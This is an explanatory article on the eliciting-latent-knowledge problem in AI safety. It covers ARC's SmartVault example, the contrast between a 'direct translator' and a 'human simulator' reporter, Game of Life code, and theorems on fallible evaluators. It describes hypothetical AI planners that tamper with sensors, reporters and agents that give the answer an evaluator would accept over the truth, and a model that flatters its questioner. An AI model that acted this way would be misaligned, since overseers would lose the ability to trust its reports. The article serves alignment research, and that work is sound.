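# Human simulators as the core of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

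## The problem of getting a predictive model to say what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem, in machine learning theory and AI safety, of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its trainers cannot check for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and gave it its present form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Trainers can reward answers that they know to be right, but a capable model may come to represent things that no trainer can see or follow, and trainers cannot tell which answers about those things are right.

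### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too numerous and intricate for the owner to operate, so the owner builds an AI system to run them. The system's central part is a predictor, a model trained to take in camera images and a candidate sequence of actions and forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch and rate some of the forecast videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast gets a high predicted rating.

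A person can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated, and the owner can judge those only by the forecast video. A plan that stops a thief yields a video of a diamond on its pedestal. So does a plan that leaves a fake on the pedestal, or one that lets the thief walk out with the diamond while a screen in front of the lens plays a recording of the room. Because the videos look the same, the owner rates the plans equally, and the search is no more likely to select the one that keeps the diamond.

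More cameras or more attentive raters might help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on either, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat these measures too, and because the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. Developers could also decline to build systems that pick plans nobody understands, but if such systems work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one. The vault is a caricature, but the same failure can occur in more mundane settings. In Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology*, an AI that designs a computing cluster corrupts the benchmarks its developers use to measure the cluster's performance.

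ARC proposes asking the predictor, which assumes that the predictor contains the relevant information. In the plan with the screen, the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. A model with no internal representation of the screen would have predicted that the theft would leave the pedestal empty and that the camera would show it empty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) states the general requirement that a predictor of this kind must model both the world and the camera through which it receives its observations.

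One correct forecast is not enough to show that a model knows the screen is there. A model that always forecast a diamond would also have been right in this case, and nobody would say it knew anything. We can credit a model with knowledge if it forecasts well over many plans, including some where the camera shows an empty pedestal, because good forecasts then depend on whether the screen is there. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list informal signs of it. One that captures this point is that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that correlation is part of the cause of the model's low loss (the measure of error that training reduces). They defend posing the problem without a definition by arguing that every proposal so far fails in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew better. That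 is a fair defence of using the word to refute proposals, but it would give little help to someone who wanted to certify that a proposal works.

The reporter is the part that answers questions. In ARC's design, it is a second output stage on the predictor's network and shares all the computation used to work out the situation. It reads the predictor's internal state, takes a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and returns an answer. If the reporter were honest, the owner could reject a plan after a single "no" without needing to understand how the tampering worked.

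### Bayes nets, latent variables and ontologies

ARC modeled the predictor's state as a Bayes net so that it could reason concretely about what a reporter might do with that state. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it.

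Three variables are enough to model a simple vault. Let D stand for "the diamond is in the room", T for "a screen in front of the lens is playing a recording of the diamond", and C for "the camera shows a diamond". Arrows run from D to C and from T to C. Suppose D is true with probability 0.9 and T with probability 0.05, independently of each other, and C is true whenever at least one of D and T is true.

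A viewer who sees a diamond on camera, and has nothing else to go on, can reason backwards through the net. C is false only when D and T are both false, which has probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. So C is true with probability 0.905, and the probability of D given C is 0.9/0.905, or about 99.4%. The viewer is therefore nearly certain that the diamond is safe. Now suppose a predictor has inferred from the plan that the thief will remove the diamond and put up the screen. It has D false and T true, so the net gives C true, and the predictor predicts the same picture the viewer sees even though it has the diamond gone.

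The predictor's net in Christiano and colleagues is much larger, with variables for anything from the diamond's location to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes a joint probability distribution over all the other variables, and outputs its distribution for the rest of the video. If it predicts a diamond on camera because of a screen, that joint distribution must somehow reflect the screen. ARC assumes that people also reason with a net of their own, which they fill in after seeing both parts of the video and the list of actions.

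D and T are latent variables, quantities that a model infers rather than observes. A variable can be latent for one agent and observable for another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable as observable if an agent has immediate access to it when making a decision, and as latent otherwise. Its example is Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet was latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle found it with a telescope. In ELK, "latent" means latent for the person who asks the question. The AI may observe the variable directly, or it may have the same data as the person and infer more from them. For example, a drone's operator can receive every reading from its laser rangefinder and still not know what shapes the readings describe.

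A mind's or model's ontology is the set of variables it uses to describe the world, and the predictor's ontology may differ from a person's. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Converting between these two is easy, because one can search the points for the diamond and see which of the person's options covers its location. Other ontologies could be much harder to convert between, and ARC's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

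Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on that mapping, under the name "ontology identification", well before 2021. Christiano and colleagues credit this work and considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification". They chose a new name partly to suit readers who think in terms of machine learning, and partly because a trained network may contain nothing like a tidy model of the world.

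One objection to using Bayes nets is that a large neural network is unlikely to be one, and ARC agrees. ARC uses them as a test, because a training method that is supposed to work for any predictor has to work for a Bayes net. Success with Bayes nets would not show that the method works on real networks, and ARC planned to try messier models next if it succeeded. It also expects messiness to make honest reporting harder, if it makes any difference, though it has no experimental evidence for this judgement.

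### The baseline and what it leaves open

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with questions whose answers people know. At first, a weak AI runs the vault, and anyone who watches the video and reads the actions can tell what happened. The AI may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but so clumsily that everyone notices. People label these scenes, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The trainers hope it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger planner takes over and people can no longer tell what happened. This hope seems reasonable because the predictor has already inferred the situation, and describing it may well be the most natural way to answer.

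Two quite different reporters fit the labels equally well. One translates the predictor's internal state into human terms, and the other predicts what a person who watched the video would believe. The two give the same answers where people judge correctly, so they have the same loss, and the data doesn't determine which one training produces.

The problem remains in much this form. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), a paper on teaching models to generalise to stronger oversight, introduces ELK through the same pair of reporters. Two months earlier, Friedl and colleagues considered an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have the same report, so they can check its answers about rain. But nobody measured sunshine, and no reward in training can depend directly on whether the sun shone. Friedl and colleagues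 proved that in such settings, no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is never wrong. An agent trained this way may still turn out honest if the learning happens to generalise in the right direction.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests training strategies through a game between two roles, which one researcher can play alone, rather than waiting to see how learning happens to generalise. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a test case, for instance a predictor that does inference in an unfamiliar Bayes net. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case, and the breaker answers with a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then try to show that the breaker's story is impossible or contradicts itself. Unless the builder succeeds,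 the strategy has failed, however unlikely the story is, and the builder needs another.

The breaker wins only with a story in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. This excludes puzzles such as whether a thief who swaps a diamond's atoms one by one over many years has stolen it. The story must also be coherent. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes an AI that predicts video by simulating the world at the level of atoms, but then notices that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. He dropped that version and kept a weaker one that raised the same difficulty, in which the AI's model is merely lower-level or more alien than ours.

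ARC had two reasons for requiring a method to work even in the worst case. The first was practical. Thinking of one way a method could fail is much faster than finding out how it behaves on real systems, and a method that passes doesn't depend on guesses about what future AI will look like. ARC also worried that a technique that works on systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and no time to find another. Neither reason shows that a worst-case solution exists. In his report with colleagues, Christiano put the chance of one for ELK at perhaps 50%.

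The method can reject a strategy that would have worked on every system anyone will ever build, and repeated counterexamples can lead researchers into contrived cases. Christiano concedes part of this in *My research methodology*, where he allows a good chance, again perhaps 50%, that theory will yield no large insight and that only experiments matter. The game is easier to defend as a way to clarify a problem. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats it as cooperative, and to an extent as the ordinary method of philosophy. A counterexample is then useful even if no machine ever behaves that way, because it reveals an assumption that the strategy's author had not noticed.

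In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered money for any strategy that got past all the known counterexamples and forced the breaker to find a new one. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. It sorted most of the proposals into families and gave counterexamples to them. ARC has since moved towards explaining mechanistically how trained networks produce their behaviour, to predict how they will generalise. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives that programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the work obsolete.

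Christiano and colleagues write that the hard core of ELK at first seemed to be finding any training objective that prefers the reporter that translates the model's knowledge to the one that predicts human belief. By the end of their report, they doubted whether there was a single fundamental difficulty. It is still unclear whether separating the two reporters is the core of ELK, or whether a trainer could rule out every reporter that imitates human belief and still not have one that tells the truth.

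It is also unclear whether anyone can state the difference between the two reporters without a model of human thinking. "Diamond" and "room" are human concepts, and a reporter that translates correctly has to get them right. Perhaps a trainer could recognise correct translation from the structure of the predictor alone, or from features that any good model of the world would share. If not, the trainer will need some account of human concepts, and perhaps of how people get from evidence to belief.

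## The direct translator and the human simulator defined

ARC wants a reporter it calls the direct translator and worries about one it calls the human simulator. Both take a question and the predictor's internal state as input, so they must differ in what they do with that state.

### Two functions of the same internal state

Let z be the predictor's internal state once it has worked out what will happen in the vault. A person answers a question q by consulting the relevant variables of their own, a step called Answer here. In Christiano and colleagues' account, both reporters finish with Answer but differ in how they fill in the person's variables.

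The direct translator fills them in with a translation map τ, which takes the predictor's internal state to values of the human variables:

direct translator(q, z) = Answer(q, τ(z))

The human simulator needs two functions. Extraction, e, takes from z only what a person would see, namely the first part of the video, the list of actions and the forecast for the rest of the video. Human inference, h, takes these observations to the beliefs that a person would form on seeing them:

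human simulator(q, z) = Answer(q, h(e(z)))

The translation map is a set of functions, one for each human variable, and each may draw on many of the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing fields. A person asks it whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI's state may contain nothing that represents the chair, but a correct translation still gives "yes" if the chair has stayed where it was. If someone has swapped it for a lookalike, the answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it would be plainly wrong. The person would say "the same chair" in both cases, and so would the human simulator.

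If two internal states contain the same video and actions, the human simulator by definition gives the same answers for both, even if the states differ about the diamond, while the direct translator can give different answers. Giving the same answers in such cases is a useful sign that a reporter is a human simulator, but it isn't sufficient, since a reporter that answers "yes" to everything also does this without simulating a human. The two reporters agree on questions about the video itself, such as whether the camera shows a diamond.

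Christiano and colleagues say that the direct translator fills in the human variables with what a person *should* believe, and the human simulator with what a person *would* believe if they saw the video and the actions. On the reading that fits the definition, a person should believe whatever the predictor's information implies, put in the person's terms. "Should" can't mean what the video justifies, because a reasonable viewer of the thief's recording concludes that the diamond is safe, and it can't mean what is true, because the predictor may be mistaken. "Would" is hypothetical, since nobody has to watch the video for the simulator to produce its answer.

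*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes the direct translator as faithfully reporting what the model internally represents. This description is adequate when the model and the questioner share their variables. Read literally, though, it leaves out τ, and nobody could learn anything about the chair from a faithful printout of field values.

A human simulator needs a model of human inference. A predictor trained on videos of people probably already contains one, which the reporter might reuse. Christiano and colleagues prefer to consider a reporter that models people on its own, because this requires fewer assumptions and applies to predictors in any domain. So a human simulator is possible even where the predictor has no model of people.

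The evaluator need not be a person either. Friedl and colleagues use the name "evaluation simulator" for an agent that answers with the best guess of whatever mechanism checks its answers. In one of their examples, an agent trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct may instead learn to predict the engineer's label, even when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Their formal definition gives the evaluator a correct model of the world and restricts only what it can observe, which they admit is too optimistic. Christiano and colleagues assume less about h, since a person may have a poor model of the world as well as a limited view of it, although ARC also considers simulators whose inference is better than any actual person's.

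### A numerical case

Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose a person thinks a theft has probability 0.01, and that a thief tampers undetectably with the camera with probability 0.01. A thief always takes the diamond. If there is undetectable tampering the camera shows a diamond anyway, and otherwise it shows an empty pedestal. A video that shows the diamond then has two possible explanations. Either there was no theft, which has probability 0.99, or there was a theft with tampering, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The person's belief that the diamond is there is therefore

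0.99 / (0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.9999.

The predictor has the same list of actions, but it calculates that those actions will probably let a thief put a recording in front of the lens. It predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and it assigns probability 0.95 to the diamond being gone. When asked for the probability that the diamond is in the room, the direct translator outputs 0.05. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's state, repeats the person's calculation and outputs 0.9999.

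If the predictor's probability that the diamond is gone falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and its forecast stays the same, the translator's answer rises to 0.95 and the simulator's doesn't change. Suppose instead that the predictor stays the same, but after a year with many burglaries people put the probabilities of theft and of undetectable tampering at 0.5 each. On seeing the same video, they would then put the probability that the diamond is in the room at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67, and the simulator's answer would fall to match. The translator's answer would stay at 0.05, because the burglaries don't change what "the diamond is in the room" means.

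The direct translator would have to change if the meanings of human words changed. If people began to count a good glass copy as a diamond, and the thief had left one on the pedestal, the correct translation would be that a diamond is in the room. People might still draw the same conclusions from videos as before. The direct translator depends on what human words refer to, and the human simulator depends on how people get from evidence to belief, so either can change while the other stays fixed.

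In this case the forecast video was certain. When it isn't, the human simulator's answer combines the predictor's probabilities with the person's, and the result can be odd. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. One of the vault's actions is to access one memory location repeatedly, which looks harmless but can corrupt the camera. Given that action, the predictor assigns 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, so there is about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. A person who sees no significance in the action assigns 1% to each, so if the diamond then looks safe on camera, the person finds the two explanations equally likely.

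The direct translator gives a 1% probability that the diamond is safe. The human simulator gives 25%, which is the 50% chance the predictor assigns to a reassuring video multiplied by the person's 50% trust in such a video. A person who had seen only the action would also have said 1%. The simulator's answer is therefore a prediction of what people will think after seeing what the predictor expects the camera to show, rather than a report of what they think now. In this case, it is further from the predictor's own estimate than the person's guess without the video.

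### The Game of Life version

The vault story doesn't specify what the predictor's internal state is. Christiano and colleagues also give a version in code, set in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by John Conway. It runs on a flat grid of cells, each alive or dead, with eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

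The people in this example see only the total number of live cells in each 1000 by 1000 block. They describe their world in terms of objects, which they recognise by size and behaviour. An A has size 4 and stays still, a B has size 3 and moves back and forth, and a D has size 5 and moves diagonally. They call anything that confuses them Active or Stable. They also have rough rules about where objects come from, for instance that something Active emits a D on 2% of steps.

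One of their questions is where the D at (4, 10) at time 30 will be at time 34. The answer is (5, 11). The list of objects gives the D's speed as 1, which must mean one cell every four steps. The question supplies the starting position, so people can answer it if they know how a D moves. Finding the position from the counts would be much harder, because a D moving within a block doesn't change the block's total.

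The predictor's internal state is a probability distribution over histories of the whole grid that obey the rules. The function `prediction_logic` starts from the predictor's prior over these histories, gives probability zero to every history that conflicts with the counts so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. To forecast, the predictor draws a history from this distribution and reads off its counts.

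The direct translator, `intended_translator` in the code, answers questions about the probability that a given location contains a given object at a given time. It first calls `convert_pattern`, which converts an object's name into a pattern of cells. For a D, this is the five-cell pattern called the glider. Coordinates give the column, counted from the left, and then the row, counted from the top. An object's location is the top left corner of the square it occupies. The D at (4, 10) can consist of the live cells (5, 10), (6, 11), (4, 12), (5, 12) and (6, 12). After four applications of the automaton's rules, the live cells are (6, 11), (7, 12), (5, 13), (6, 13) and (7, 13), the same shape one column to the right and one row down.

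To find the probability of a D at (5, 11) at time 34, the translator goes through every grid history in the predictor's distribution and looks at the grid at time 34. Where it finds the pattern in the right place, it adds that history's probability to a running total, and the total is its answer. (At times 31 to 33 the five cells form other shapes, so a full `convert_pattern` would have to return several patterns for a D.)

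The human simulator goes through the same grid histories but reduces each to its block counts. It passes the counts to `human_inference`, which is h in this example. That function should start from people's prior over histories of objects, rule out every history that would have produced different counts, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The simulator then adds up the probabilities of the object histories with a D at (5, 11) at time 34, and weights the result by the probability of the grid history that the counts came from. As in the robbery example, this combines the predictor's forecast with the person's reading of it.

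The printed code for `human_inference` mistakenly begins by calling `predictor_prior`, the predictor's distribution over grid histories, instead of `human_prior`. The surrounding text leaves little doubt about this, since it describes people as reasoning about objects and giving low prior probability to objects that behave unexpectedly. The code also defines `human_prior` just above but never calls it, and the next lines apply a function meant for object histories. As printed, the code would have people reason from the predictor's knowledge of cells, which they lack. The translator's last line has a smaller mistake, since it tries to sum the entries of its running total, which is a single number.

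With `human_prior` restored, the thief's screen has a counterpart here. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people know of only one place that launches Ds, always along the same diagonal. When a difference of five moves from one block's count to the next, they can tell where the D is from then on. One day the counts change in this way because debris on both sides of the boundary settles at the right moments by coincidence. People who saw the counts would be 98% sure of a D. The predictor assigns 90% probability to debris and 10% to a D, so the translator answers 0.1 and the simulator 0.98.

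In this case the predictor has the same counts as the people and no extra sensor. Its prior is better because it models the rules that cells follow and can infer which causes are likely to produce such counts. Which of the two reporters is the simpler program depends on how many cells the objects contain.

### Where convert_pattern comes from

In the code, the body of `convert_pattern` is a comment stating that the function returns the cell pattern corresponding to a given object. No part of the example derives this correspondence. The people couldn't write the function, because they have never seen a cell. The predictor's state doesn't contain the correspondence either, since no five cells in its grid histories are labeled "D". Christiano and colleagues, who can see both descriptions from outside, supply it themselves by setting objects and patterns side by side and remarking that the reader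 may already have guessed the match.

A reader can guess from the list of objects that a D is a glider, because a D has size 5 and moves diagonally, as a glider does. But the list is also the main part of `human_prior`, from which `human_inference` starts. So although the translator never runs human inference, whoever writes its translation map has to consult part of the same human model. In this example, they need to know only what people take a D to be like, not how people weigh the counts or what mistakes they make in doing so. People's beliefs about Ds are also true of exactly one kind of pattern here, which makes the match much easier than if some of those beliefs were vague or false.

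The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, a December 2022 post by Christiano, tries to assume less prior knowledge. Its scientists have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, that each report whether their own cell is alive. B fires 100 steps after A on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often as it would if the sensors were independent. The scientists suppose that an object travels from A to B and call it a glider, so they can refer to it before they know that it consists of five live cells. If they could find the part of a trained predictor that accounts for the correlation, they might learn the glider's pattern without help from anyone who already knew it.

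In this approach, people would contribute a correlation they had noticed and a name for its cause. ARC did not claim to have made the approach work. Things other than gliders can contribute to the same correlation, including, at least in principle, a machine someone built out of cells to convince the scientists that a glider is passing. ARC expected that some other causes would probably still fit, however precisely the scientists specified gliders.

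The Game of Life also makes τ unusually easy to define. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues concede that they can't specify precisely what the translation functions should do, or even why they should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the person's model both make good predictions because each corresponds to reality in some way. A correct translation would then go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from reality to the person's variables. In the Game of Life, the first step is trivial because the predictor has learned the true laws of its world. The second takes only a lookup table because the objects are exact patterns. What the translator should answer is therefore clear, but the example doesn't show that a translation map exists for a predictor whose concepts are only roughly right.

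### Lies, ignorance and mistakes

When the human simulator reports a stolen diamond as safe, its answer is false even though the predictor had the information to do better. That alone does not make the answer a lie, because a lie in the ordinary sense requires a speaker who means to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. The definition of the human simulator doesn't mention such an aim, or even whether the answer is false. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a language model answers by calculating what its questioner is most likely to believe. It says yes when asked whether it is now completely honest, and when asked for an important insight, it replies that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems. This reply flatters and delights the questioner, although the calculation includes no aim to flatter.

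The human simulator also behaves differently from a liar. A liar covering for the thief would have reason to deny the theft even when the camera shows an empty pedestal, perhaps by claiming someone has taken the diamond for cleaning. The human simulator reports the theft in that case, because anyone watching would conclude that the diamond had been stolen. It can't persuade people of anything they would not have concluded from the video and the actions.

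Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent believes is most probable, and truthful if it gives the actual value. Their definition of honesty doesn't refer to intention. By this definition, the simulator's "yes" about the stolen diamond is dishonest if we count the predictor's probabilities as the beliefs of the whole system. The definition assumes that the agent and the questioner share all their variables, so an honest answer requires no translation map. They flag this as a limitation, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world. Where the variables differ, the direct translator is the natural candidate for an honest agent, but only if a translation map exists.

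Ignorance is a different failure because it lies in the predictor. Suppose the predictor, like the person, has missed the tampering completely and gives a probability of 0.9999 that the diamond is safe. Both reporters then answer 0.9999 and are badly wrong. No change to the reporter would help, because the predictor has no knowledge of the tampering to elicit. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee in this position. He relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and when he honestly passes on one of their rare mistakes about an offside, nobody with his information could have done better.

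A second referee has all the information he needs but draws the wrong conclusion from it, because he believes that someone has bribed his linesmen. They are always right, but when they report that a player was onside, he disregards them and rules out the goal. He too honestly reports what he believes, and he means the same by "offside" as everyone else, so his only mistake is about the linesmen.

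The vault's predictor can make a mistake like his. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the diamond being gone when the diamond is still on its pedestal. The direct translator answers 0.05, which faithfully reports a false belief, while the human simulator's answer of 0.9999 is far closer to the truth. So people can't tell from a single answer which reporter produced it, even if they later check whether the answer was right. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and truthful answers coincide if the agent's observations are enough to settle the question and its model of the world is good enough to use them. These conditions rule out both referees' mistakes, but they don't determine whether the agent will report its own best guess or its evaluator's.

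A reporter can also mistranslate. If `convert_pattern` returned the four-cell pattern of an A when asked for a D, the reporter's answers would be wrong even with a perfect predictor, and they would not match what people believe either. People could catch such a crude error by asking a few questions about Ds whose answers they already knew.

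## Why correct training answers do not separate the two reporters

The argument that correct labels are not enough has four premises. Trainers score a reporter only by comparing its answers with labels. On every training question, the label matches both what the predictor's state implies and what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Trainers know of nothing else in the training that favours one reporter over the other. Once a stronger planner runs the vault, people will be wrong about some things the predictor gets right.

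If all this holds, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, and the trainers do not know which one they will get.

The easiest premise to attack is that the label always matches what an observer would believe. The owner might be able to find questions that an observer would get wrong but someone else knows the answers to. Christiano and colleagues tried three sources of such labels, each better informed than the one before.

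### Labels from people who know more

The simplest source of correct answers is the person who ran the vault. An operator works the vault by hand, tries to fool a second person who is watching the video, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person might think of. The operator uses one and the observer checks three. If both choose at random, the observer misses the tampering 97 times in 100 and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same mistakes, and is penalized for them because the operator knows what happened. The translator does better, although it is also penalized whenever the operator fools the predictor.

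However, the operator's plan contains nothing that the observer could not have followed if the operator had explained it. So a reporter could simulate somebody who has only human concepts but checks all hundred vulnerabilities. Christiano and colleagues note that perfect inference is infeasible in general. For example, an observer might need exponentially long to recover a text that the operator has encrypted. But the reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the hacked camera will show a diamond, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter that searches hard enough through human concepts will presumably find it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the translator also gets the answer wrong, so neither reporter has an advantage in either case.

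The two reporters give different answers after training, when the planner exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to everyone. Searching through human concepts will not reveal this. A human operator who found the same actions would probably have stumbled on them, and would be as surprised by the result as the observer. Christiano and colleagues add in a footnote that a reporter predicting the operator's labels might instead conclude that somebody has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions, since that may be the best explanation of such a clever plan.

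If the problem is that people don't understand transistors well enough, AI systems could help them learn. Several proposals for doing this safely, including debate and iterated amplification, break a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. People would then do science much faster, and an operator could use the new knowledge to tamper with the camera. In that case, even perfect inference with the old human concepts would get some of the labels wrong.

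The surviving simulator reasons as the best-informed people would. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its loss, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than science needs. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, with a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train. ARC wants a solution to ELK that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, so the scientists may run out of resources before they learn everything the predictor has learned. The labels are right and the simulator matches them up to that point, after which the planner can use something that none of the labelers understood.

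This step is less secure than the one before because it depends on the budget limit and on science needing more resources than gradient descent to learn at least some things. Christiano and colleagues call the claim about resources superficially plausible, and they allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. In their game, the breaker doesn't have to disprove this and can deny that people would discover a given fact by a given experiment.

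The last source of labels, a proposal called imitative generalization, avoids the gap by letting people adopt what gradient descent finds. A system considers possible changes to the human Bayes net and learns to predict the forecasts people would make after adopting each one. It then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. The hope is that people would gain an excellent theory of transistors while still using "diamond" and "robber" as before. They could then label scenes that the best scientists could not have understood on the same budget.

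The best Bayes net may have no variable for the diamond, or it may keep a variable of that name but change what it means, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted such a net could predict the video very well and still be unable to label anything except the video. This problem is called ontology mismatch. In the earlier steps, the trainers had correct labels and a simulator matched them, but here the trainers can't produce the labels at all.

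Christiano and colleagues don't think this is hopeless. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that renders the result as video. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might find the parts that correspond to people and chairs in a few years, and the match might be obvious once we had it. But Christiano and colleagues have no account of how people would recognise the right match for any net. Without one, the trainers must go back to fitting a reporter to the cases they can label, and the search may again return a simulator.

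### Honesty in a causal influence diagram

The steps of the argument before ontology mismatch apply to any source of labels, human or not, because a reporter can fit the labels by predicting what that source would produce. Friedl and colleagues formalize this observation as a theorem using causal influence diagrams.

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of variable. Decision variables represent an agent's choices, and the arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it makes that choice. Utility variables represent the reward. A policy gives the probability of each choice for every set of observations, and an optimal policy has the highest expected reward. A distributional shift replaces the probability tables of some variables. For example, an AI that answers questions about the weather undergoes a distributional shift if it is moved to a hotter country.

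In the example of the agent that judges code, let Y be whether the code is correct, D the agent's answer and E the verdict of the engineer who checks it. The reward U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. The developers can make U depend only on variables they observe, so if the engineer can't observe Y, there is an arrow from E to U but none from Y to U.

The definitions separate truthfulness from honesty with two diagrams, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the agent represents it. An answer is truthful if D equals Y in the actual world, and honest if D is the most likely value of Y in the agent's own diagram, given what the agent has observed. An agent is truthful only if all its answers are truthful under every distributional shift, and the same standard applies to honesty. An agent that answers truthfully about ordinary code but not about devious code is therefore not truthful.

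By Theorem 4.1, these two standards coincide for an agent with enough information and a good enough model of the world. The agent has enough information if, given its observations, one value of Y has probability 1 in the true diagram. Friedl and colleagues measure the agent's capability by regret, the expected reward it loses compared with an optimal policy. Two of these colleagues, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, had earlier shown that an agent whose regret stays low under a wide range of shifts must have learned nearly the right causal model. The error in its probabilities shrinks in proportion to its regret. Once that error is below one half, the agent gives the true value a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct.

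The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with a single decision and a single utility, provided that the best policy depends on the state of the world and that the answer affects the reward only directly. Code seems to be a good case for the theorem. A program's text and a statement of what the program should do generally determine whether it is correct, so a sufficiently capable reader has all the information it needs.

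Rewarding truth also gives agents that lack information a reason to be honest while the correct feedback lasts. Friedl and colleagues suppose that an infallible video system reviews every decision of the referee who trusts his linesmen. He earns the most by giving his honest best guess each time, even though some guesses will be wrong.

Economists have other devices with this effect. In a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidders can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to them. Proper scoring rules do something similar for forecasters by rewarding them according to the probability they gave to what happened. Friedl and colleagues explain that neither solves ELK, because the auctioneer has to hand over the object and the scorer has to learn the outcome. A trainer who wants to ask an AI about things nobody will ever check needs it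 to be honest when no reward follows.

### Two theorems about fallible evaluators

An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, on some training distribution, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every agent that is optimal on the training distributions is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator.

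Suppose that 90% of programs with a certain unusual structure are faulty, but the engineer passes 95% of them because the fault is hard to see. The agent has learned both facts. Its expected reward is 0.95 for answering "correct" and 0.05 for answering "faulty". The honest answer is "faulty", so an honest agent gives up most of the reward on these programs and can't be optimal.

Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer always spots the fault but presses the wrong key for 5% of programs, answering "faulty" still earns 0.95 on average for a program the agent knows is faulty. The engineer's most likely verdict is still the true one, so honesty remains optimal.

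Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Its proof compares a goal that rewards giving the best guess about the truth with a goal that rewards matching the evaluator. On the training distributions, the evaluator's verdict always agrees with that best guess, so the same policies are optimal for both goals. An agent that competently pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore also optimal in training by the standard of the first, and a training strategy that doesn't distinguish between optimal agents may output it. This agent answers "correct" when given code written to hide a fault from the engineer. Friedl and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

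The assumption that the evaluator has a correct model of the world doesn't fit the code example very well. The engineer and the agent read the same program, so an engineer with a correct model would reach the same conclusion as the agent. An engineer who misses a subtle fault has a worse model, or less skill in using it. The proofs don't seem to depend on the assumption, since they use only a reward for matching E and a difference between E and the truth. The theorems should therefore also cover evaluators who have all the evidence and misread it, as people do in the Game of Life example when they mistake debris for a glider.

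### What the impossibility result assumes

Theorem 5.2 of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The reward in the theorem depends only on variables that the developers observe, which include the agent's answers and normally exclude its beliefs. A method that reads the agent's internal state could tell apart two agents that have behaved identically. Friedl and colleagues recommend work on such methods but offer no solution.

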